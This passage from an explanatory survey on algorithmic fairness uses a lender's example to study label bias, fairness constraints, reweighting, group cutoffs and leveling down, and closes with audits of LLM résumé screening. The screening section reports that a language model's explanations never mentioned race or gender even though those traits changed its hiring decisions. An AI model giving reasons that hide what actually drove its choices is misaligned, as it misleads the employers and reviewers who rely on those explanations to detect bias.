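| No constraint: approve A's strong files, refuse all of B | 850 | 1,100 |
| Equal opportunity: approve strong files in both groups | 950 | 800 |
| Refuse everyone | 1,750 | 2,000 |
| Approve everyone | 2,250 | 2,000 |

The right rule needs to be compared only with the last two rows, refusing everyone and approving everyone. Blum and Stangl show that any other pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity can be changed, without adding recorded errors, until it departs from the right rule in only one direction and by the same amount in both groups. The number of recorded errors then changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the minimum must be at the right rule or at one of these two extremes. The two inequalities ensure that it is at the right rule. If group B made up more than 75% of applicants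 and the lender's other numbers stayed the same, refusing everyone would produce fewer recorded errors than the right rule.

According to the theorem, equal opportunity works no matter how many of B's good outcomes are recorded wrongly, as long as some are recorded correctly, B is at most a quarter of the population, and the best rule is wrong about less than a third of people. But the theorem assumes unlimited data. If 99% of B's repaid loans were not recorded as repaid, only five would remain, and the lender would have to estimate B's true positive rate from those five.

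Reweighting is less reliable when records have more than one fault. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group has the good outcome, here repaying a loan. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom 200 would repay. The records omit 400 of the 600 defaulters and list 100 of the 200 repayers as defaulters. That leaves 400 people, a quarter of whom are recorded as repaying, the same share as in group A. The weights therefore change nothing, even though half of the repayers are mislabeled. Requiring equal opportunity still recovers the right rule in this case.

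The assumption that errors are random matters more. Suppose the lender's clerks still made 250 errors in B, but all in strong files. The records would then show 150 repaid loans among B's strong files and 100 among its weak ones, so the right rule would have a recorded true positive rate of only 60% in B. To raise it to 80%, the constrained model would also approve half of B's weak files at random. It would make 950 true errors, fewer than the 1,100 without the constraint but more than the right rule's 800.

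### Why equalized odds rejects the right rule

When the labels are wrong, the additional check in equalized odds does harm, even though checking both kinds of mistake seems safer. In the earlier audit, the wrong labels raised the correct rule's measured false positive rate to 40% in B, compared with 20% in A, so the rule fails the constraint.

The only cutoffs that satisfy equalized odds here are those that approve everyone or refuse everyone. If the lender can decide some files by lottery, the most accurate rule on the records approves B's strong files and makes the decisions about A worse until A's false positive rate matches B's 40%. The lender would refuse 100 of A's strong files and approve 400 of its weak ones. Measured by true outcomes, this rule makes 1,100 errors, as many as the model that refused everyone in B.

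Blum and Stangl show that the problem remains even if the inputs predict true outcomes perfectly. The correct rule then makes no mistakes in group A. In group B, it approves everyone who would repay, including people wrongly labeled as not repaying, so its recorded false positive rate is above zero.

When the only problem with B's records is that people are missing, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity. The theorem therefore gives a developer a reason to find out what is wrong with the data before choosing a fairness measure.

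### Does demographic parity fail?

Demographic parity recovers the right rule from the lender's records, although Blum and Stangl say it cannot do so from either kind of biased data. The right rule, approving strong files, approves 50% of each group, so it satisfies the constraint. It also makes the fewest recorded errors of all the rules with equal approval rates, including lotteries. The extreme alternatives are again refusing everyone, which makes 1,750 errors, and approving everyone, which makes 2,250.

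The paper's worked example involves missing people rather than wrong labels. Suppose B has 1,000 people, half of whom would repay, and the inputs predict repayment perfectly. If the records omit half of the repayers, 250 repayers and 500 defaulters remain. The right rule approves a third of B's records but half of A's, so it violates demographic parity. That argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to wrong labels, because changing a label doesn't change who is in the data or whom a rule approves. For label bias, the paper says only that demographic parity has "similar limitations", which is wrong for data like the lender's.

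*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives two inequalities that determine when demographic parity recovers the right rule. For the lender, these come to 0.40 and 0.65, the same as for equal opportunity. Simple algebra shows that the conditions for the two measures are always identical when the only fault is random errors in B's good labels.

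Their result is less convincing when people are missing from the data. Its inequalities also hold in Blum and Stangl's example, but a simple count there shows that the right rule breaks the constraint. The derivation appears to calculate approval rates over the whole original population, not over the records that remain. A lender could do something similar by measuring approval rates on all its current applicants, since demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes.

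Demographic parity can even be the better choice if the label errors aren't random. When the clerks' 250 errors were all in strong files, the lender approved half of B's weak files to satisfy equal opportunity. Using demographic parity, the lender would still have chosen the right rule, because comparing approval rates doesn't require labels. The lender would still have to assume that the two groups should have equal approval rates.

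### Relaxing the assumptions

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. This is unrealistic, because a bank can be nearly certain about some applicants and have little idea about others. Sharma and Deshpande prove that equal opportunity can still recover the best rule when the chance of a mistake varies between people, provided that it never exceeds some limit below one half. This limit replaces η in the same two inequalities. They also show that in Blum and Stangl's setting the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, so equal opportunity will not recover the best rule if either fails.

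For people whose true probability of repayment is close to 50%, a slight distortion in the labels can change the best decision. Sharma and Deshpande therefore let the model leave a case undecided, at a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the best model decides only when the probability of repayment is at least 80% or at most 20%, and passes the rest to a person. If that model satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the same inequalities hold, training under the constraint recovers its decisions in those cases for any pattern of repayment.

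They also prove a version for models that can't learn every possible rule. It requires that the best available model remain the best when the outcome probabilities are slightly distorted, and that the bias be limited. Their other results concern data that become biased again at each stage of collection, and give limits on what a constraint can correct.

All these results assume that the best model is already fair on the true outcomes. They also rely on simple descriptions of bias, which their authors acknowledge can't represent how historical and social biases really enter data.

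### Estimating the bias in the labels

Blum and Stangl's method doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, but Jiang and Nachum (2019) try to in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that whoever assigned the labels wanted to be accurate but was biased, so the recorded labels are as close to the truth as they can be for a given amount of bias. Under their measure of closeness, the bias multiplies the odds of a good label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Weighting the records by the inverse of that factor cancels the bias. Training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of people.

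Nobody knows the factor in advance, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial and error. They train a model, measure how far it is from meeting a fairness criterion, adjust the weights in proportion to the violation, and retrain.

When the lender's model is trained to meet demographic parity, the first model approves nobody in B and 37.5% of all applicants. If the step size is 1, the algorithm then raises B's coefficient from 0 to 0.375. This multiplies the weight of B's recorded repayers, relative to its recorded defaulters, by e^0.375, or 1.45. The multiplier needs to be 1.5 to change any decisions, so the next model makes the same ones. After the second adjustment, the multiplier is e^0.75, or 2.12, and the model approves B's strong files. Both groups now have a 50% approval rate, and the algorithm makes no further changes.

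The decisions are right, but the weighted records imply that 59% of B's strong files will repay, when 80% will. A lender that set interest rates from these predictions would overcharge the people it had just started to approve. Stopping later wouldn't fully solve this, because the lender's errors don't fit the assumption. They divided the odds of a good label by 6 for strong files (from 4:1 to 2:3) but by only 2.25 for weak files (from 1:4 to 1:9), so no single multiplier can correct both.

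The best test of the method used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and required the model to predict that digit 10% of the time. They measured accuracy against the correct labels:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Adjusting predictions after training | 89.8% |
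| Adding a penalty for violating the constraint | 94.1% |
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |
| Correct labels | 97.9% |

The weights undid most of the damage, but the researchers had supplied the true share of 2s among the digits, about 10%. A lender would need to know B's true repayment rate to do the same. The paper's other tests used ordinary fairness data sets and measured accuracy against recorded labels, so they can't show whether the method recovered the true labels.

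### The same records in another world

The main objection to these corrections is that the records may be accurate. If people in B really repaid less often, the lender would have the same records, and the model without a constraint would be the right one, with 850 errors. The equal opportunity constraint would raise the number of errors to 950, because the lender would approve 500 more people, of whom 200 would repay and 300 would default.

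Blum and Stangl's theorem applies to only one of these two worlds because it assumes the groups' true base rates are equal. They admit that this may be unrealistic in some settings. The surveys of drug use mentioned earlier support the assumption for drug offenses. It is much more doubtful for loan repayment in the United States, where differences in wealth and income can affect the ability to repay.

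Someone may still want the constraint in the second world because they believe that people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan whether they are in A or B. That is a reasonable moral position, but they can no longer argue that the constraint makes the lender's predictions more accurate.

Hardt and colleagues show that some ambiguity remains even when the labels are correct. They construct two situations, each with two groups of equal size, in which 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the good outcome. In the first, the outcome depends directly on group membership, and the best score adds a bonus or penalty for the group to a financial measure. In the second, the outcome depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the best score is wealth alone. The outcomes, groups and scores have the same statistical pattern in both. Satisfying equalized odds means removing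 the adjustment for group in the first situation and introducing one in the second. A developer who sees only the data can't tell whether the correction removes different treatment of the groups or creates it.

### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that much of the disagreement about fair algorithms comes from unstated assumptions. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision should depend from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might want to admit determined students, for example, but have only a survey score meant to measure determination. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, any claim that a decision is fair requires an assumption about how the measurements relate to them.

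One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are nearly accurate. It suits methods that treat people with similar records alike. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, so any large difference in the measurements is a distortion. It suits methods that equalize results across groups. Friedler and colleagues prove that such methods avoid discrimination if the assumption is true. If it is false, the methods can discriminate against the group that would do better, by giving its members worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

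The lender's two worlds match these assumptions. If B's records are accurate, the "what you see is what you get" assumption holds and the unconstrained model is right. If the groups repay equally often, the constraint is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the same reasoning to tools that predict reoffending.

"We're all equal" can also express a moral choice. A college may accept that applicants from poor neighborhoods are less well prepared, but decide not to hold this against them because they didn't choose their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the factual and moral versions as one assumption because the mathematics is the same, but the consequences for the lender differ. If the groups truly repay equally often, the constraint prevents 300 errors. If they don't, and the lender equalizes approvals because it considers the difference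 unjust, the constraint adds 100 errors, and some of the borrowers it was meant to help will default.

### How much the lender has to believe

The lender can decide whether to use the constraint without being sure which worldview is right. Suppose it thinks there is a probability w that half of B's repaid loans are wrongly recorded, and a probability 1 − w that all the records are right. The constraint prevents 300 errors in the first case and adds 100 in the second, so it reduces the expected number of errors if 300w is greater than 100(1 − w), which means w is above 25%. The figure would be higher if the lender considered a default worse than a missed borrower.

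The groups don't have to repay at equal rates, either. The lender should approve B's strong files if more than half of them repay, and 200 of the 500 are already recorded as repaid. If just over 50 of the 300 recorded defaults are wrong, approval is the better decision, even though B's strong files would still repay much less often than A's.

Recent methods replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, assume that the developer has a small data set whose labels are free of group bias. Their program learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each ordinary training record, with higher weights for records more compatible with the clean set. It also pulls the models it learns for different groups toward a common center so that the largest group doesn't dominate, which could be a mistake if the groups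 follow different patterns. Someone still has to collect the clean labels, because the method can't create them.

The lender could settle the question with a small clean sample and no new algorithm. If it checked payment receipts for a random 60 of the 300 recorded defaults among B's strong files, the break-even point would be 10 wrong labels. Finding about 40 would be strong evidence for correcting the model, and finding none would be strong evidence for leaving it alone. If the result were close to 10, the lender would need to check the other 240.

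## What corrections achieve in practice and what they cost

Reweighting, constrained training and separate cutoffs all lead to the same decisions on the lender's records, but their results differ on real data. Large comparisons suggest that separate cutoffs, one of the simplest methods, are hard to beat for equalizing error rates on tabular data. But most comparisons judge the methods by recorded labels, so they can't show whether a correction improved decisions or only made the records look more equal.

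### Does anything beat separate cutoffs?

Since Hardt and colleagues proposed separate cutoffs in 2016, hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two mistakes distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required the cutoffs to equalize error rates exactly but allowed newer methods to leave a small gap. They also compared methods that used different underlying models, so a new method might look better only because its model predicted better.

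To compare the methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each model by choosing the cutoffs that make it most accurate, regardless of fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are without a fairness constraint. They then take the most accurate unprocessed model and choose new cutoffs for every size of gap in equalized odds, from zero to the gap it started with.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six data sets, five of them from a 2018 US census survey. In every test, setting a separate cutoff for each group on the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, whatever gap between groups was allowed. Cutoffs also take little computation, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training took about ten times as long as training the same kind of model normally. The other fairness methods were still useful, because they produced the most accurate model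 on three of the five census tasks.

This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' proof about ideal predictions. But under predictive parity, the best rule may also need a maximum score, according to work cited in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026). A lender would then refuse its safest applicants in one group just to lower the share of that group's borrowers who repay.

A broader benchmark appears less favorable to cutoffs. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute, drawn from 44 data sets. No method was consistently best, and rankings varied considerably between combinations. Many of the corrections changed a model's accuracy or fairness by 0.01 or less. But the researchers applied the cutoffs to a logistic regression, not to the most accurate model available, and they didn't compare methods at the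 same remaining gap. Their results therefore don't contradict Cruz and Hardt, but they show what a developer can expect from standard software.

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the best training weights. The program starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and combines and alters the most successful sets over 50 generations. The researchers compared these weights with the Kamiran–Calders weights and with no weighting on 11 data sets. They scored each method on the whole range of trade-offs it offered between prediction and fairness. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 data sets. When the fairness goal was to equalize how often the model missed good outcomes across groups, they beat both on only 2. Overall, the Kamiran–Calders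 weights did not differ significantly from no weighting.

The scoring favors the evolutionary method over the Kamiran–Calders formula because the method tries many sets of weights, while the formula gives only one. Moving the cutoffs also produces a range of trade-offs, and it requires training one model instead of a thousand. Saini and colleagues did not test this approach, so their study gives no reason to prefer evolved weights to cutoffs.

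Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data, so their findings may not hold for images. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image collections. They first tuned an ordinary model carefully, and most of the specialized methods did not reliably improve on it. The most successful method, RandAugment, trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images and was not designed for fairness. Accuracy for the worse-served group rose on six collections and stayed the same on the seventh. In their results, the accuracy gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven because the better-served group gained more, although Tan and colleagues say that the method consistently improves parity.

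### When cutoffs widen the gap

Separate cutoffs can also widen the gap they are meant to narrow. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a standard software implementation on eight prediction tasks, including reoffending, income and loan default. Requiring demographic parity narrowed the gap between groups in the rate of favorable or unfavorable predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

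The five failures with large gaps come from avoidable mistakes. Four involved tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. With a logistic regression, the gap between the highest and lowest groups seemed to grow from 55 points to 71, but it fell from 39 to 19 when only groups of at least 30 people were counted.

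In the fifth case, Narla chose the cutoffs using the same records that trained the model, a random forest. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for those records are a poor guide to its scores for new people. On data about students' grades, the cutoffs widened the gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36. Cutoffs chosen on records kept out of training reduced the gap to less than 1 point.

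The evidence that cutoffs harm nearly fair models is weaker. All four cases come from two lending data sets, and the largest increase was in the gap between types of business, which rose from 0.9 points to 3.1. Narla says this introduces the harm that the constraint was meant to prevent, which seems an overstatement.

An institution that can't use group membership in its decisions might try adjusting a single cutoff for everyone. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of prediction systems controlled by outside vendors, found that this had little effect. It argues that one cutoff cannot equalize the rates of groups with different base rates, but it sometimes can. A 30% cutoff would approve half of each group in the lender's records, although 50% of A and 25% of B repaid. This works because nobody in A has a score between 20% and 40%. Real applicants' scores are usually spread over the whole range,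 so lowering the cutoff to approve more of B would also approve more of A.

### How much accuracy a correction costs

The reported loss of accuracy from corrections varies widely. Narla predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, with race as the protected attribute. The same constraint removed at least 96% of the gap for three kinds of model, but it lowered accuracy by between 1 and 16 percentage points. On COMPAS and census income data, the loss was at most 3.5 points.

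The fairness constraint does not account for all of the lost accuracy. The original models used the standard cutoff of 50%, while the corrected ones used cutoffs that maximized balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer outcome as much weight as the common one. That change can lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the study did not measure the two effects separately.

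Tan and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to test two methods that penalize differences between groups during training. One lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%, and the other lowered it to 80.3%. A developer who finds that a correction greatly reduces accuracy should therefore try another method before concluding that fairness requires such a loss.

All these figures compare predictions with recorded labels. When the lender requires equal opportunity, its decisions become 7.5 percentage points more accurate, but a benchmark based on its records would show a loss of 2.5 points. Few studies can measure the actual change in accuracy. Jiang and Nachum could do so with handwritten digits only because they had added the label errors themselves.

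Records can also make a failed correction look successful. Narla cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalize the groups' base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from an audit study showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

Some corrections rely on one group having better labels than another. Parikh and colleagues train an image model on how people outlined objects for each group, then have it draw every outline in the style of a chosen reference group. The lender could similarly score everyone as a member of A and approve applicants with strong files in both groups, but it would refuse everyone if it scored them all as members of B.

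When nobody knows which group has the better labels, Parikh and colleagues' program can choose the group whose labels the model fits most easily early in training, though they warn that this group may simply be easier to predict. In the lender's case, this rule could fail when the records are worst. With half of B's repaid loans mislabeled, A's labels are slightly easier to predict. If the clerks had mislabeled 60% of those loans, more of B's labels would be the same, and B's squared error would fall to 0.146, below A's 0.160. The program would then choose B as the reference, and the lender would refuse everyone.

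### Leveling down

A program can equalize results for two groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Suppose a cancer test finds 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another. Deliberately missing some of the first group's cancers would close the gap, and would count as a success under a fairness measure based only on the gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this leveling down. They object that it harms people for no benefit and defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. They do not object in the same way to losses that make someone else's gain possible, as when a clinic has a fixed number of places.

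Saini and colleagues give an example with six applicants. At first, the model rejects both people in group A and approves three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still rejects both people in A but approves only one in B. Its predictions are still correct for four of the six applicants, and the gap in approval rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25 only because fewer people in B are approved.

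Narla's test on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, had a similar result. Before the correction, the model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterward it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%, while about 20% actually defaulted. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would have treated the income groups equally by refusing far more people in all of them. The switch to balanced accuracy may have caused part of the increase in predicted defaults.

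Leveling down seems to be common in image models. Tan and colleagues looked for versions of each method that improved accuracy for both groups, and chose the best compromise when they found none. Apart from RandAugment, the methods still lowered accuracy for both groups in 39 of 83 combinations of method and image collection, and raised it for both in 22. In 9 they helped the worse-served group at the other's expense, and in 13 they did the reverse. Many of the losses were small. On the celebrity photographs, for instance, one penalty lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 89.1% for the better-served group and from 83.8% to 83.2% for the other.

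*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight correction methods on five tabular data sets with four kinds of model. The disadvantaged group received favorable decisions more often in 64% of cases, and the advantaged group received them less often in 52%. Kamiran–Calders weights, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate of favorable decisions from 35% to 38% and lowered the advantaged group's from 49% to 45%. The researchers call this a zero-sum trade-off, in contrast to the leveling down that others had found in images and text.

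The two findings may not conflict, because they concern different measures. A developer can raise a group's approval rate just by lowering its cutoff, but usually can't raise accuracy for that group without better predictions. In 61% of cases, the methods also increased mistaken approvals in the disadvantaged group, giving favorable decisions to more people whose recorded outcome was bad. The study counts this as a benefit to the group, but a loan may not benefit someone who can't repay it.

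### Rules that avoid leveling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum for every group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers. This gives developers no reason to make the test worse for a group that is already above the minimum. The lender could require its model to approve at least 80% of the people recorded as repaying in each group. The model would then start approving B's strong files without changing its decisions about A.

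Baumann suggests keeping the demand for equality and adding a second demand, that no group end up worse off than it would be without the correction. This also rules out leveling down, but sometimes no model can meet both demands. If a model is right about 90% of people in group A, and no available model is right about more than 80% in group B, the developer must either accept a gap or make predictions for A less accurate.

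Other rules give up equality and look for a model that nobody could improve for one group without harming another. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) recommends this because methods that equalize errors may do so by making predictions worse for everyone. Several models usually pass the test, so the developer still has to choose. Suppose the lowest error rate that any model could achieve is 10% for A and 20% for B, and the developer has three models:

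| Model | Errors in A | Errors in B | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 24% | Keep each group close to its own best possible result |
| Second | 19% | 21% | Minimize errors for the worse-served group |
| Third | 24% | 24% | Equalize the errors |

The third model is an example of leveling down, since the first is much better for A and just as good for B. Choosing between the first two is harder, because the second makes 3 fewer errors per 100 people in B but 7 more per 100 in A. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares rules for making such choices and proposes another, which makes the smallest proportional improvement in any group as large as possible.

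Chen and colleagues also applied a correction only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall rate of favorable decisions was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they corrected both groups. This would suit a lender that can make more loans, but not a college with a fixed number of places.

### New people and new places

A correction can fail in a new region even if the model predicts equally well there. Suppose the lender approves applicants with strong files, who make up 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and then opens a branch elsewhere. People with the same kind of file repay at the same rates as before, but only 30% of B's applicants have strong files, compared with 50% of A's. Of 1,000 applicants in B, 240 with strong files and 140 with weak ones would repay. The lender therefore approves only 63% of B's good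 borrowers (240 of 380) and 30% of B's applicants overall.

The lender could choose new cutoffs for the branch, but this might be costly. To approve 80% of B's good borrowers again, it would have to approve about 320 applicants with weak files, chosen at random, and 256 of them would default. Whether that is the right response depends on why the lender wanted equal rates.

The effects of corrections are often unstable even when the model stays in the same setting. Tan and colleagues used one part of each image collection to choose a version of each method and another part to test it. For the 12 methods other than RandAugment, the effect on the two groups fell into the same category both times in only about half of cases, so a method that seemed to help both groups at first might harm one or both when tested. Cruz and Hardt's results were steadier, but they trained and tested their census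 models on data from a single year. Narla only simulated later changes. These studies are therefore poor evidence that a correction would keep working in a different hospital or a later year.

### A trial in child protection

The best evidence about a tool in actual use comes from a randomized trial in a US county, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have minutes for each case and investigate about 30%. For a random selection of reported families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score but looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

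Foster care placement was a poor label in theory because it is an official decision, and Rambachan and Roth showed that a model trained to predict such decisions can inherit the officials' prejudice. But the researchers judged the results by whether children later came to harm, using hospital records, which the agency doesn't produce.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the tool. The teams investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of the others, without investigating more cases overall. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income were about half as large as in the comparison group.

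The reductions in the gaps were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The result for race is especially uncertain, because only 4% of the sample of 4,681 were Black. The evidence on investigations is somewhat better. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after accounting for differences in risk. With the tool, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as rarely as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm.

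The trial tested the tool together with the people using it, so it doesn't show that the model was unbiased. Simulations suggest that following the score automatically would have led to worse results and more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, but the county never tried this. In the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected very little of the bias in the scores. The social workers may have done better because they discussed each case in a group and had information that the model lacked, such as details of the latest report. Their notes suggest that the score left them more time to consider how a family's circumstances had changed.

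According to Grimon and Mills, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted a trial of a similar tool at another agency, and the trial was too small to detect effects on children. It therefore left open whether the benefits carry over.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Companies increasingly use large language models to read résumés. These models learn from huge amounts of text, not from one employer's records, so the employer can't correct the training data. The employer can instead give the model instructions or, if it has access, change the model's internal computations.

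Earlier researchers found that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all of the difference by race or gender in paired tests with job or credit applications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the test with real résumés from information technology workers. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the instructions against bias.

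Adding details about Meta brought the differences back. The open model Mistral Small went from favoring Black candidates by 2 percentage points to favoring them by 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored them by 6 to 9 points. Every clear difference favored Black candidates over white candidates or women over men. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description of its culture changed the results little. Other studies that Karvonen and Marks cite found smaller gaps, of 1 or 2 points, or a similar bias against men.

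The difference disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who checks a model's explanations for bias could therefore miss it.

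Editing the model's internal activations worked much better. Karvonen and Marks ran texts about Black and white people through a model and compared the average activations in each layer. The difference gives a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. They then changed every activation v to

v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is how far the activation lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, for example, an activation at 5 moves to 4, and so does one at 3. They did the same for gender.

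This reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using texts that signaled race more directly. That is encouraging because hiding names would not have removed this proxy. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

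Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Removing the direction completely, instead of moving activations to the midpoint, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. But MMLU does not measure how well a model chooses employees. Like the lender's model, an edited model could also pass a paired test and still be unfair.

Editing also requires access to the model's internal workings, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally has to rely on instructions or ask the provider to make the change. The three commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. The realistic tests covered only hiring, so a bank can't assume that its model would favor the same groups. It also can't assume that an instruction that works on a short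 sample application would still work when the prompt includes its full lending rules.

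## Approving a model and watching it in use

After the tests and corrections, a reviewer has to decide whether the lender may start using the model to refuse applicants. The reviewer has to choose a fairness measure and the largest gap the lender will accept, judge the evidence for the recorded labels, and find out whether another model would work as well while treating group B better. The lender should settle the measure and the gap before testing, because a model that fails one measure can often pass another.

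In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of American lenders' fairness programs, participants said that companies test for disparities in different ways, partly because regulators had never specified how to do it.

The reviewer could ask for the check of 60 payment receipts as evidence that the labels are correct. Without such a check, the test results show only how well the model reproduces the records.

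### What counts as equally accurate

American lawyers call the fairer model a less discriminatory algorithm. It serves the lender's purpose about as well as the current model but produces a smaller gap between groups, usually in approval rates. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three limits lenders set on how much performance a fairer model can lose. One allows a loss of one or two percentage points in accuracy or another measure. Another allows any loss within the current model's margin of error. The third allows a less accurate model if it still beats an earlier version of the lender's system.

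The choice of margin can decide the result. These are three models the lender could train on its original records, which list half of B's repaid loans as defaults:

| Inputs | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes | Approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and file strength | 78.75% | 72.5% | 50% and 0% |
| File strength and district | 77.5% | 71.75% | 47.5% and 2.5% |
| File strength | 76.25% | 80% | 50% and 50% |

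If the lender's current model uses file strength and district, dropping district lowers recorded accuracy by 1.25 points. A reviewer who allows a two-point drop would accept the change, but one who allows only a one-point drop would reject it. If the reviewer instead allows any drop within the margin of error, the decision depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test records the margin is 2.6 points, so the fairer model qualifies. With 10,000 it is 0.8 points, so the fairer model fails, and a lender that tests more thoroughly has less reason to change.

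Dropping the district raises the model's accuracy on true outcomes by 8.25 points. The reviewer should therefore check the labels before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

### Searching for a fairer model

One simple way to search is to train many versions of a model with different inputs and settings, discard those outside the accuracy margin, and pick the one with the smallest gap. A few participants in *The Fair Lending Model* described generating thousands of candidates this way. Others did much less, and many searched only after a model had failed their company's own test. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its case study, recommends comparing different kinds of model as well as variants of one kind.

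Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed an exact method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve everyone above a cutoff. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas describe it briefly in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). The method takes a fixed set of records and limits the false positive rate and the share of good borrowers refused. It then looks for the weights that make the gap between groups as small as possible within those limits, using a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 for approving an applicant and 0 for refusing. If the program finishes without finding a smaller gap, no linear model within those limits can have one on those records. This is stronger evidence than a failed search through thousands of candidates, but it doesn't cover other kinds of model or future applicants.

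Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, there is always a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of records and has no gap on another. The rule can be a stored list of people to approve, made up of everyone in the first set who repaid and everyone in the second set, whether or not they repaid. No lender could use such a rule, yet it beats any real model on both measurements. They conclude that a definition based only on measured accuracy and gaps cannot work. A court also has to judge whether a proposed alternative is reasonable, for example by checking whether it is much more complicated than the lender's model. This is especially hard for courts because they have no unused data on which to test the alternative.

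A lender that compares many candidate models can be misled in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and the lender measures each on 500 people per group. Chance typically moves each measurement by about 3 points. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be close to zero. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the lender tests all the models on the same people. The lender can guard against it by testing the chosen model once more on people whose data played no part in the search.

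Laufer and colleagues also calculate which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are possible for groups with given sizes and base rates. Suppose half of A's 3,000 applicants would repay, but only a quarter of B's 1,000. A perfectly accurate model would approve 50% of A and 25% of B, a gap of 25 points. To close the gap with the fewest errors, a lender would approve 250 people in B who will default, which lowers accuracy to 93.75%. If a lender's model is less accurate than that, the base rates alone don't force it to have a gap. But the lender may not have the inputs it would need to find a rule that closes the gap without losing accuracy.

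Finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Laufer and colleagues argue that this will rarely stop a lender from finding a good alternative. When they generated models at random, some had smaller gaps on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

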